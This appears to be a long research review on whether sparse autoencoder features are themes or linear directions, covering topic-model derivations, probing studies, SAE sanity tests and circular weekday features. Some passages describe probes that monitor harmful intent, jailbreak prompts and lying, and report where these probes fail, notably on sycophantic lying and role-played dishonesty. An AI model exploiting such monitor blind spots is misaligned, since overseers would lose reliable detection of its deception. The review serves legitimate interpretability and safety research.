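SAE-TM has the most coherent topics on average, though not the most diverse. Part of its lead comes from performing more consistently across datasets. With 500 topics, CombinedTM beat SAE-TM at intruder detection on newsgroup posts (43.46% to 36.76%) and restaurant reviews (43.25% to 37.93%), but it failed on film reviews, with a coherence rating of 4.66.

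These scores are for merged groups of units. Each SAE had 3,072 units, so a topic contains about 60 units on average in a set of 50 topics, and about six in a set of 500. Six units that each represent a different breed of dog would merge into a very coherent topic about dogs. A topic can therefore score high even if its individual units are much more specific than a theme.

The way the word lists were built also favours themes. Girrbach and Akata removed very common words such as "the", ignored word order, kept only the 5,000 most frequent words in each dataset, and reduced every word to its dictionary form. A unit that tracked the past tense would still get a word list, but the list could not show tense, because "walked" had already become "walk". Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that document embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style, and that some image units represent things that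 are hard to put into words. Those units tend to get lists of frequent words.

Another test gives the topic reading weaker support. Phi-4 was given a document with one topic that was active for it and one that was not, and classified each as relevant or irrelevant. On average, it classified only 38% of SAE-TM's active topics as relevant, compared with 29% for the best baseline. Girrbach and Akata explain that active topics are often broad and so harder to match to a document. They also concede that a unit's strength does not always reflect the importance of its topic. This is a difficulty for a topic model, where the normalised strengths should give each topic's share of the document.

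These faults matter less for surveying a large collection, because errors on single documents can average out. The results of such a survey can also be used without steering a model. The method found more plants and animals, and fewer people, in the image dataset ImageNet than in three datasets collected from the web. Among about 178,000 Japanese woodblock prints, it found that domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and then declined, while nature and architecture became much more common in the twentieth century.

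### Why a topic could still be steerable

"Topic" is a technical term in LDA. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues say that they call LDA's latent variables topics to help intuition, and that they make "no epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in describing probabilities over words. Blei later added that the name is retrospective. The results look like topics because of how the statistics of language interact with LDA's assumptions. With other data, the same mathematics may produce units that nobody would call themes. So even a correct derivation of the SAE loss from a topic model would not settle whether a given SAE's units are thematic.

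The derivation also removes the part of the model that could have made steering difficult. In the original five steps, a topic is a cloud of directions. A cooking topic might contribute one vector for a text about baking and a rather different one for a text about knives. Adding the average of these vectors to an activation would then be a crude way to make a model write about cooking. The second assumption reduces the cloud to a single direction, so more cooking content always adds more of the same vector, which matches the direction view.

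Taken literally, the topic model suggests a way to edit an embedding. In the example above, the solution was (2, 1), or two thirds A and one third B. To swap those shares while keeping the total strength the same, we add (−1, 1), which gives (1, 2). Clamping B to a high value instead raises both B's share and the total strength. Setting B to 20, for example, gives (2, 20), which is 91% B at more than seven times the original strength. If SAE features are topics, exchanging one for another may be a better edit than turning one up. This would still be steering along a direction. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) builds topic models from SAE features and derives working steering vectors from the topics.

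### The same loss without topics

Vision researchers arrived at this loss in the 1990s without using topics. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) models an image patch as a sum of small template images, each with its own amplitude, plus noise. "Overcomplete" means that there are more templates than the patch has dimensions, as in most SAEs. Because the templates overlap, the method uses only the few needed for each patch. Olshausen and Field proposed that this strategy could explain the behaviour of simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle rather than to themes.

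Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, gave the amplitudes a Laplacian prior, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The most probable amplitudes under this prior minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty, for the same reason as in the topic model. If the amplitudes can't be negative, this is the SAE loss.

The topic prior and the sparse-coding prior can be identical. Suppose we draw the strengths of K units independently from an exponential distribution. The proportions between the strengths are then independent of their total, and every possible mixture is equally likely. A topic model with a uniform Dirichlet prior makes the same assumption about mixtures. If its total strength follows a gamma distribution with shape K, the two models assign the same probability to every set of strengths, so we could not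 tell them apart using any collection of embeddings.

Girrbach and Akata derive the loss less directly, and they make conflicting assumptions about κ. They need a large κ to treat the topics' actual shares of an embedding as equal to the mixture θ, but they later set κ to 1 to obtain the L1 penalty. For a mixture of two thirds topic A and one third topic B, the actual share of A has a standard deviation of about 0.05 when κ = 100. When κ = 1, the standard deviation is one third, and many embeddings would be nearly all A or nearly all B. Sparse coding gives the same loss without this conflict. SAE-TM can still work well as a method, but the loss is no reason to prefer topics to independent features.

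In general, you can't tell from a loss which assumptions lie behind it. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* considers signals with added Gaussian noise. It proves that, for any prior, the *average* of the possible signals, weighted by their probability, also minimises a squared error plus some penalty. This penalty generally differs from the one the same prior gives when finding the single most probable signal. In *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, Gribonval extended the result to problems where the data are a linear function of the unknowns plus noise, as in an SAE's decoder. Interpreting a penalty as a prior is therefore only one of several options, and working out what that prior means is a further step.

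### Documents and tokens

Whether SAE features are thematic depends on what the SAE is trained on. Girrbach and Akata used embeddings of whole documents and images, and their general-purpose text SAE was trained on embeddings of passages of one to ten sentences. An embedding of a passage has to summarise it, so we would expect much of the embedding to represent subject matter. Most of the SAEs in the steering debate were trained on a language model's activations at single tokens, which also encode grammar and whatever else helps the model predict the next word.

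*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data within one language model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A standard SAE learned to rebuild the activation at each token, while another, Mean-Chunk, learned from the same billion tokens to rebuild the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. The team then sampled 1,000 units at random from each SAE and looked at ten texts that strongly activated each unit. A unit counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. By this test, 17.2% of the standard SAE's units were high-level, compared with 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's.

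Averaging over a passage therefore makes units considerably more thematic, so results from document embeddings probably overstate how thematic token-level units are. The test also accepted shared functions, so the share of true themes in the standard SAE may be even lower. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) also found evidence against reading features as themes. It examined the SAE features that ranked highest in a search for reasoning and found that between 30% and 78% of them, depending on the model, layer and dataset, relied heavily on a few particular tokens. These features were not a random sample, but a unit that fires on a few tokens is neither a theme nor the reasoning variable the researchers were looking for.

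### The argument from failed steering

Girrbach and Akata don't test steering themselves. The experiments in the main text concern topic quality and the contents of datasets, and none of the eight appendices covers steering. The usual steering test wouldn't be possible with the networks they used, which turn texts and images into embeddings and don't generate text.

Girrbach and Akata's best argument is that the topic reading explains failures that others have found. In their ICML summary, they say that SAE features sometimes disappoint as "control knobs" because each is a thematic ingredient that works in combination with others. They cite the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), where SAEs steered worse than simple baselines, and work in which SAE features did worse than linear probes. This explanation is plausible, because if the network represents "French cooking" through a cooking unit, a France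 unit and several others, turning up one of them will produce only part of the concept.

But that would also happen if each unit were a good direction with an overstated label. Bad labels are a real possibility. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name SAE features, which brought steering close to a standard fine-tuning baseline on the same benchmark, although prompting still worked better. The chosen features were already in the SAE, and many had topic labels such as "baseball". If being a topic made a unit unsteerable, better labels should not have helped so much.

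A direct test would compare broad and narrow units from the same SAE. If the topic reading is right about steering, the broad units should steer worse. Wang and colleagues came closest to this test, but they compared whole SAEs. Mean-Chunk had about twice the standard SAE's share of high-level units and steered best of the five types they trained. Another type, Cross-Chunk, was trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage, which rewards encoding whatever subject the two passages share. It was the best at finding passages from the same document, but not at steering.

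## Evidence from probes

If truth or harmful intent is a direction, a linear probe trained on labelled examples should find it and still work on quite different examples. A probe that has only learned the subject of its training examples will fail when the subject changes, or when harmless texts share the subject of harmful ones. Probing can therefore help decide between the two views, but only with controls for subject.

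### Controls

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. With an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can separate 1,000 examples almost however we label them. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels and training a new probe. The new probe may still fit its training examples, but it should do no better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on. Researchers can also train a probe on a network with random weights, which shows how well a probe can do without anything the model has learned.

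Labels may also correlate with something superficial. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a "floor", the score of a classifier that uses only the wording of the text. Testing a probe on a held-out domain, with subjects or sentence types absent from its training data, reveals whether it relies on cues that work in only one dataset. Finally, a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can show that information is present even when a linear probe can't detect it.

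Many of the results below are AUROC scores. An AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

### Pieces on an Othello board

The Othello model mentioned earlier is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of moves, with no board in its input. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

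Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the accuracy of linear probes depended on the labels. Linear probes that classified each Othello square as black, white or empty were 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer. Guessing the most common state of each square at each move gives 62%. Nonlinear probes with the same labels reached 98.7%. But when the labels were "mine", "yours" and empty, relative to the player to move, linear probes reached 99.6%. A linear probe on an untrained model never exceeded 37%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures.

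To see why the labels matter so much, let m be +1 for a piece that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A piece is black exactly when m·t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no such sum separates black pieces from white ones. A nonlinear probe can separate them because it can multiply m and t.

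Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector for one square to the residual stream. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test positions, changing the colour of a piece cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with a more complicated edit based on the nonlinear probe. The same few vectors per square worked in many positions. This is good evidence for the direction view, which predicts that adding a given vector will have the same meaning whatever the starting activation.

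The model's board representation did not fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the right legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in those positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so a model can use a variable without depending on it entirely.

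### Truth and association

Researchers know which variables to look for in Othello because the game has exact rules, but in language they have to guess. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly, which would not have been possible if they had only detected a theme about numbers.

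The researchers compared two ways of finding the direction, logistic regression (the standard way to train a linear probe) and the difference in means. The two classified statements about equally well in the larger models but had different effects when used for edits. In the edits, the researchers gave a model a statement about a Spanish word, asked whether it was true, and added or subtracted each method's vector at the end of the statement. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse.

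| Training statements | Vector | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
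| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The gap in the 13B model fits the example of the two cooking clusters, where the best vector for reading was a poor one for editing. But the gap is much smaller in the 70B model, and logistic regression sometimes does better there, so researchers have to measure how much the two vectors differ in practice for each model.

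The last two rows are a control, in which the training texts were not factual statements and differed only in whether the last word was likely. Probes trained on these texts did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets, but edits using the texts' difference in means still changed the models' answers considerably. One possible reason is that true Spanish statements were also much more probable as text than false ones (a correlation of 0.95). An edit can therefore succeed with a vector for the wrong property if the two properties are correlated in the test data.

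More recently, *How High Is 0.6?* tested what the truth probes track by comparing them with classifiers that use only wording. These classifiers scored close to chance on most of the truth datasets. On datasets they weren't trained on, they fell well below chance, because the cues they had learned predicted the wrong answers there. The published probes transferred far better, so they use more than wording. But the comparison can't rule out that the probes detect association, such as the link between Paris and France, rather than truth, because the wording-only classifiers have no information about the world.

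Negated statements help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects association, because "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs two associated names but is false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements without "not". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, as a detector of association would. The probes began to handle both kinds only in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only plain statements at layer 7 could have mistaken the probe's direction for a truth direction.

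Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes in later layers transferred much less well to statements that require several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the probes' directions and could improve their transfer between factual tasks.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model that only predicts text would learn to separate true statements from false ones. It reproduces the effect in a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next. Topic models also rely on what the parts of a document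 have in common. Training on shared content can evidently produce a linear variable, so the direction and thematic-cluster views are less opposed here than they seem.

### Common facts and rare facts

Much of the knowledge stored in a model consists of relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, rather than single properties like truth. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen relations in three open models. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by a linear map with an offset, W·s + b, where s is the activation for the subject ("France") and the result should decode to the object ("Paris"). They estimated W from just eight examples. This is a looser kind of linearity than a direction, because W is a matrix rather than a single vector.

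They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They also counted how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data. The success rate of the edits and this count had a correlation of 0.82. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training history is public, frequent relations had good linear maps even early in training.

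The relation between a star and its constellation was an exception to the usual link between knowing facts and representing them linearly. Its pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls such facts. The result counts against the claim that models represent everything linearly, but it is not evidence for themes, since nothing suggests that rare facts are stored that way. The link with frequency is also only a correlation, since nobody trained a model on the same facts at different frequencies to test whether frequency makes the difference.

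### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features match the variables a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should work well, especially when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

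They then imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options changed the choice in 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average score on new examples. SAE probes brought no average gain when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. With up to half the labels wrong, SAE probes did no better on average than logistic regression on raw activations. They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

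On 19.6% of the tasks tried, SAE probes that could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token. In a fairer comparison, where the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a single task, detecting whether a user's request to a chat model had harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with "jailbreaks" (text meant to make a model ignore its safety training), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data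 closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, partly because of this result and partly because of failures elsewhere.

Both teams found SAE features useful for checking datasets. In an early version of the harmful-intent data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that detected question marks was one of the best. Fixing the data also helped the ordinary probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could also find similar faults with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts to which it gave the highest scores.

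### Could themes explain the shortfall?

Suppose a thematic feature fires on anything about weapons. It will detect harmful requests well if the harmless training examples are all about cooking and homework, but badly if they include historians' questions about weapons. The DeepMind study fits this pattern, with good scores on familiar prompts and worse scores on new ones. The team's suggestion that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few SAE features also fits.

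The best-documented individual failure suggests the opposite, however. One task was to recognise texts containing the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on their French translations. The feature did not fire at all on the French phrase, and responded more to English than to any of the other languages tested. A feature for the theme of living rooms should have responded to the French texts too, so this one was too narrow. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed apparently irrelevant features from the probe, but this recovered little of the lost performance.

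Some features don't fit the theme description. One fired on ungrammatical sentences, whatever their topic. In a standard dataset where about a quarter of the grammaticality labels appeared to be wrong, it did much better on the mislabelled sentences than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset's labels. As with steering, a wrong description can cause a useful feature to be overlooked. One feature was almost perfect at recognising places in Italy, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

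Lost information is another cause. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an SAE's rebuilt activation can't contain more information about a concept than the original. Smith and colleagues measured the loss by training an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on new ones. The dictionary may also lack the right vectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the known features in artificial data.

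Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe that uses only a few features might do badly if the property it detects were spread over many. Suppose that 100 features each carry the same small amount of independent evidence about harmful intent, and that together they give an AUROC of 0.999. With normally distributed scores, any 20 of them would give 0.92 and any one would give 0.62. The property could still be a single direction in the activations, since a weighted sum of 100 dictionary vectors is also a vector. This might explain why single features did badly, but not why 20 features worked on familiar prompts and then failed to transfer.

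Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, raised a related objection to the DeepMind study. He thinks a probe restricted to a few SAE features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe even if the SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. In his view, the experiment tests the claim that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. One of the study's researchers replied that SAEs should still be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

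These results are therefore weak evidence that SAE features are themes. They do show that a property can be easy to read along a direction even when no small set of SAE features captures it, so it shouldn't count against the direction view when an SAE probe fails.

### Property or subject?

An ordinary probe for harmful intent might also be detecting only dangerous subjects. Researchers can test this by holding the subject fixed and varying the intent. Smith and colleagues did this by turning harmful requests into harmless ones, for instance by asking the model how many words the request contained. The test set used different instructions from the training set, such as repeating the text in capitals or listing synonyms. A probe that detected only dangerous subjects would have flagged these harmless prompts, so the AUROC of 0.999 is strong evidence that the probe had learned more than the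 subject. It may still have learned that requests to manipulate text are harmless, since the training and test instructions were rather similar.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, and on some existing tests of deception, such as one about insider trading. Transfer across such different subjects again shows that the probes were not simply detecting a theme.

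But the probes almost completely failed on two new kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, where the model first gives its own answer to a science question and then switches to the answer that a supposed expert prefers. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as the lie. On this second test, the probes tracked neither literal truth, which would have given an AUROC close to 0, nor whether the model was meeting the user's expectations, which would have given one close to 1.

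A probe trained on all the kinds of lying together performed well on each, including the sycophantic cases. Those cases paired each honest answer with a dishonest one to the same question, so differences in subject can't explain the result. Information about lying was therefore linearly readable in every setting tested, but a probe trained on some settings did not reliably work in others. A probe for whether a model knows it is being tested would need the same check, since test prompts and real requests usually differ in subject and format too.

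Training a model further can also weaken a probe. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B base model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### More than one direction for the same property

A successful probe shows that a property is linearly readable at a particular layer for the kinds of text tested, but it doesn't show whether the property forms one unit in the model. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on several kinds of truth and lying, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. By repeating this, they found five directions at right angles to one another, each of which separated truth from falsehood across all the kinds. After removing these and other shared directions, they found directions that worked for only one kind.

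We can't count a model's variables by counting successful probes, so it doesn't follow that the model has five general truth variables. In the example of the two cooking clusters, the texts differ in only one way. Yet after we remove the part of each activation that lies along the best readout, some of the difference in means remains, and a second probe is still right 69% of the time.

We also can't infer from a probe's accuracy which direction the model uses. Ying and colleagues added several of their directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour the correct answer slightly more. The general direction, which worked best as a general lie detector, made the model favour it slightly less. However, the general direction had also been fitted to sycophantic lying, which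 may not matter for factual questions.

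## Tests of sparse autoencoders against known structure

When an SAE feature behaves oddly, the cause could be either the SAE or the model. We usually can't tell which, because nobody knows how the model represents the property in question. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial activations from features they chose themselves, or by studying a concept whose structure they already know, such as the days of the week. They can also train an SAE on an untrained network.

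### Planted features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs on artificial data that fit the direction view exactly. Each activation is a sum of about 20 directions, at varying strengths, from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs match the data, with 3,200 units and about 20 active at a time.

In the easier version of the test, all the features were equally common. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of units active, found 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43%. The other designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

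Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Units that match no clear feature are also poor evidence that features aren't directions, since every activation in this test was a sum of directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used larger artificial datasets, in which features also correlate and form hierarchies. It reproduced several failures known from language models, including the poor performance of SAE probes, so those failures can be explained without themes.

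### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of words, which is unambiguous, mostly in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the feature for words starting with L split into two units, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. This does little harm, because both units are easy to recognise and a probe can combine them.

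Absorption is harder to notice. Unit 6510 of another SAE fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A unit specific to the word "short" fires instead, and its dictionary vector contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" unit reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other unit. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its vector, switching it off made little difference.

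This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + t. An SAE with dictionary vectors s and t needs both units at strength 1 to reconstruct it, a total of 2. If the second vector is (s + t)/√2 instead, its unit can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty if the first unit is inactive on "short". The first unit's encoder can ensure this by taking the dot product of the activation with s − t, which is 1 for other words starting with S and 0 for "short".

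Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. A linear probe could still read the first letter of "short" from the same activations, so the gap was in the SAE, not the model. Absorption might also explain why the transit unit described earlier did not activate on a text about tunnel-boring machines, if a narrower unit activated instead. The sparsity penalty can create such gaps even when the underlying features are two clean directions, and the resulting unit looks like a loose theme.

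Training doesn't always produce this pattern. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged the nested features, although merging them is the best solution to the training objective in the simplest case. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly using vectors that were mostly far from the true feature vectors.

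### The days of the week

The planted features so far were all single directions, but the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found needs two. They studied SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and reasoned that an SAE with only two vectors for a feature that fills a plane would often need both units at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large SAE should instead learn many vectors in that plane, with similar directions. So in the simpler of their two grouping methods, they linked every pair of dictionary vectors whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a group. They then rebuilt activations using only the units in one group and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others showed circles of months and of twentieth-century years.

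Plotting any two features together gives a two-dimensional picture, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a feature is really two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are either statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or never active together, as with a separate feature for each breed of dog. They call the first kind separable and the second a mixture. A circle is neither, because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

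Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first measures how much information the two coordinates share at the rotation where they share the least. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two scores combined. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-ranking groups and did not know why.

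They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 despite having the circles, so a model can have a circular feature without being able to do the arithmetic.

To intervene, the researchers fitted a probe that read a day's position on a circle from the activation at that day's token. They moved the position to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. If they moved Monday to Friday, the answer to "two days from Monday" should become Sunday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day. They also tried the plane they had found by grouping SAE vectors. In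 layer 8 of Mistral, intervening on that plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores), compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe.

### How models use the circle

These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add by moving around it. Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't add this way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that for "six months after August" the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from month questions into addition prompts made the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month.

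Feucht and colleagues found circles that represent the sum's position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10 at the layer and token where the addition happens, but they could not find the calendar circle there. Editing positions on these circles changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although the edits needed a scaling factor of ten. The model therefore computes with features of more than one dimension, but we couldn't have guessed which ones from the shape of the calendar.

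If the circle of weekdays is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also represent something. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that times of day shifted activations in Llama-3.1-8B by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by at most about a minute. An equally large push along a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

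When the researchers moved an activation around the circle at an early layer, the model's output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. They concluded that the weekdays are better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. (They caution that weekdays are discrete anyway, so colours, for example, might behave differently.)

The same study also has good evidence for directions, although this result seems to favor clusters. The researchers took short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced the weekday with each of the other six. Changing the context moved all seven activations together and largely preserved their arrangement. After the researchers subtracted the average of the seven activations in each context, the spread of activations for the same day across contexts fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The step from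 Monday to Tuesday is therefore similar in very different texts. The direction view predicts this, but there would be no reason to expect it if the days were unrelated clusters.

### Three ways to cover a curved shape

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes several ways an SAE can rebuild a curved feature. In compact capture, a few dictionary vectors span the whole shape, and the same units fire at every point on it, with strengths that vary from point to point. In shattering, each unit covers its own stretch of the shape, and units for different stretches rarely fire together. In dilution, many units cover partly overlapping stretches of different sizes.

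The team first used artificial activations, each the sum of points from a few shapes. There were eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. TopK SAEs came closest to compact capture when about four units were active per activation. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer units were active and diluted them when many more were.

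The team found dilution in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on one layer and analysed only those that accounted for more than 85% of the variance. For each known shape, such as the days, colours or years, they added units one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the shape these units could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of units exceeded the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. For years, some units fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

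Temperature is another example, described in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place. One unit, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the temperature curve, and a unit for extreme heat fires at the other. Anyone reading these labels separately would take them for two weather themes, so a unit can look like a theme because it covers one stretch of a continuous variable.

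To find out which units belong together, the team fitted an Ising model to the units' firing patterns. Physicists developed this model for large collections of interacting on–off elements. It gives each pair of units a coupling, after allowing for how often each unit fires and for the influence of all the others. The coupling is positive if the two units tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Units that jointly capture a shape have positive couplings, while units that divide it between them have strongly negative ones, so a strong coupling of either sign between two units indicates that they belong to the same group.

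In Llama, this method regrouped the units for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a shape nobody had looked for, concerning measurement error and imprecision in science. The team tested several ways of grouping units on a small set, with three units for each of three concepts. Grouping by couplings separated the concepts clearly, but grouping by the similarity of dictionary vectors, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not. The team still regards regrouping as a workaround, because units that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups.

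### A direction that detects a region

Each unit that covers one stretch of a shape has a direction as its dictionary vector, but it behaves like a detector for a region. Suppose the points of a feature lie on a circle of radius 1, and a unit's encoder takes the first coordinate and subtracts 0.9. The unit fires only on points within about 26 degrees of (1, 0), and seven such units, evenly spaced, are just enough to cover the circle. The strength of a unit's activation measures how close a point is to the middle of that unit's stretch, rather than how much of some quantity is present.

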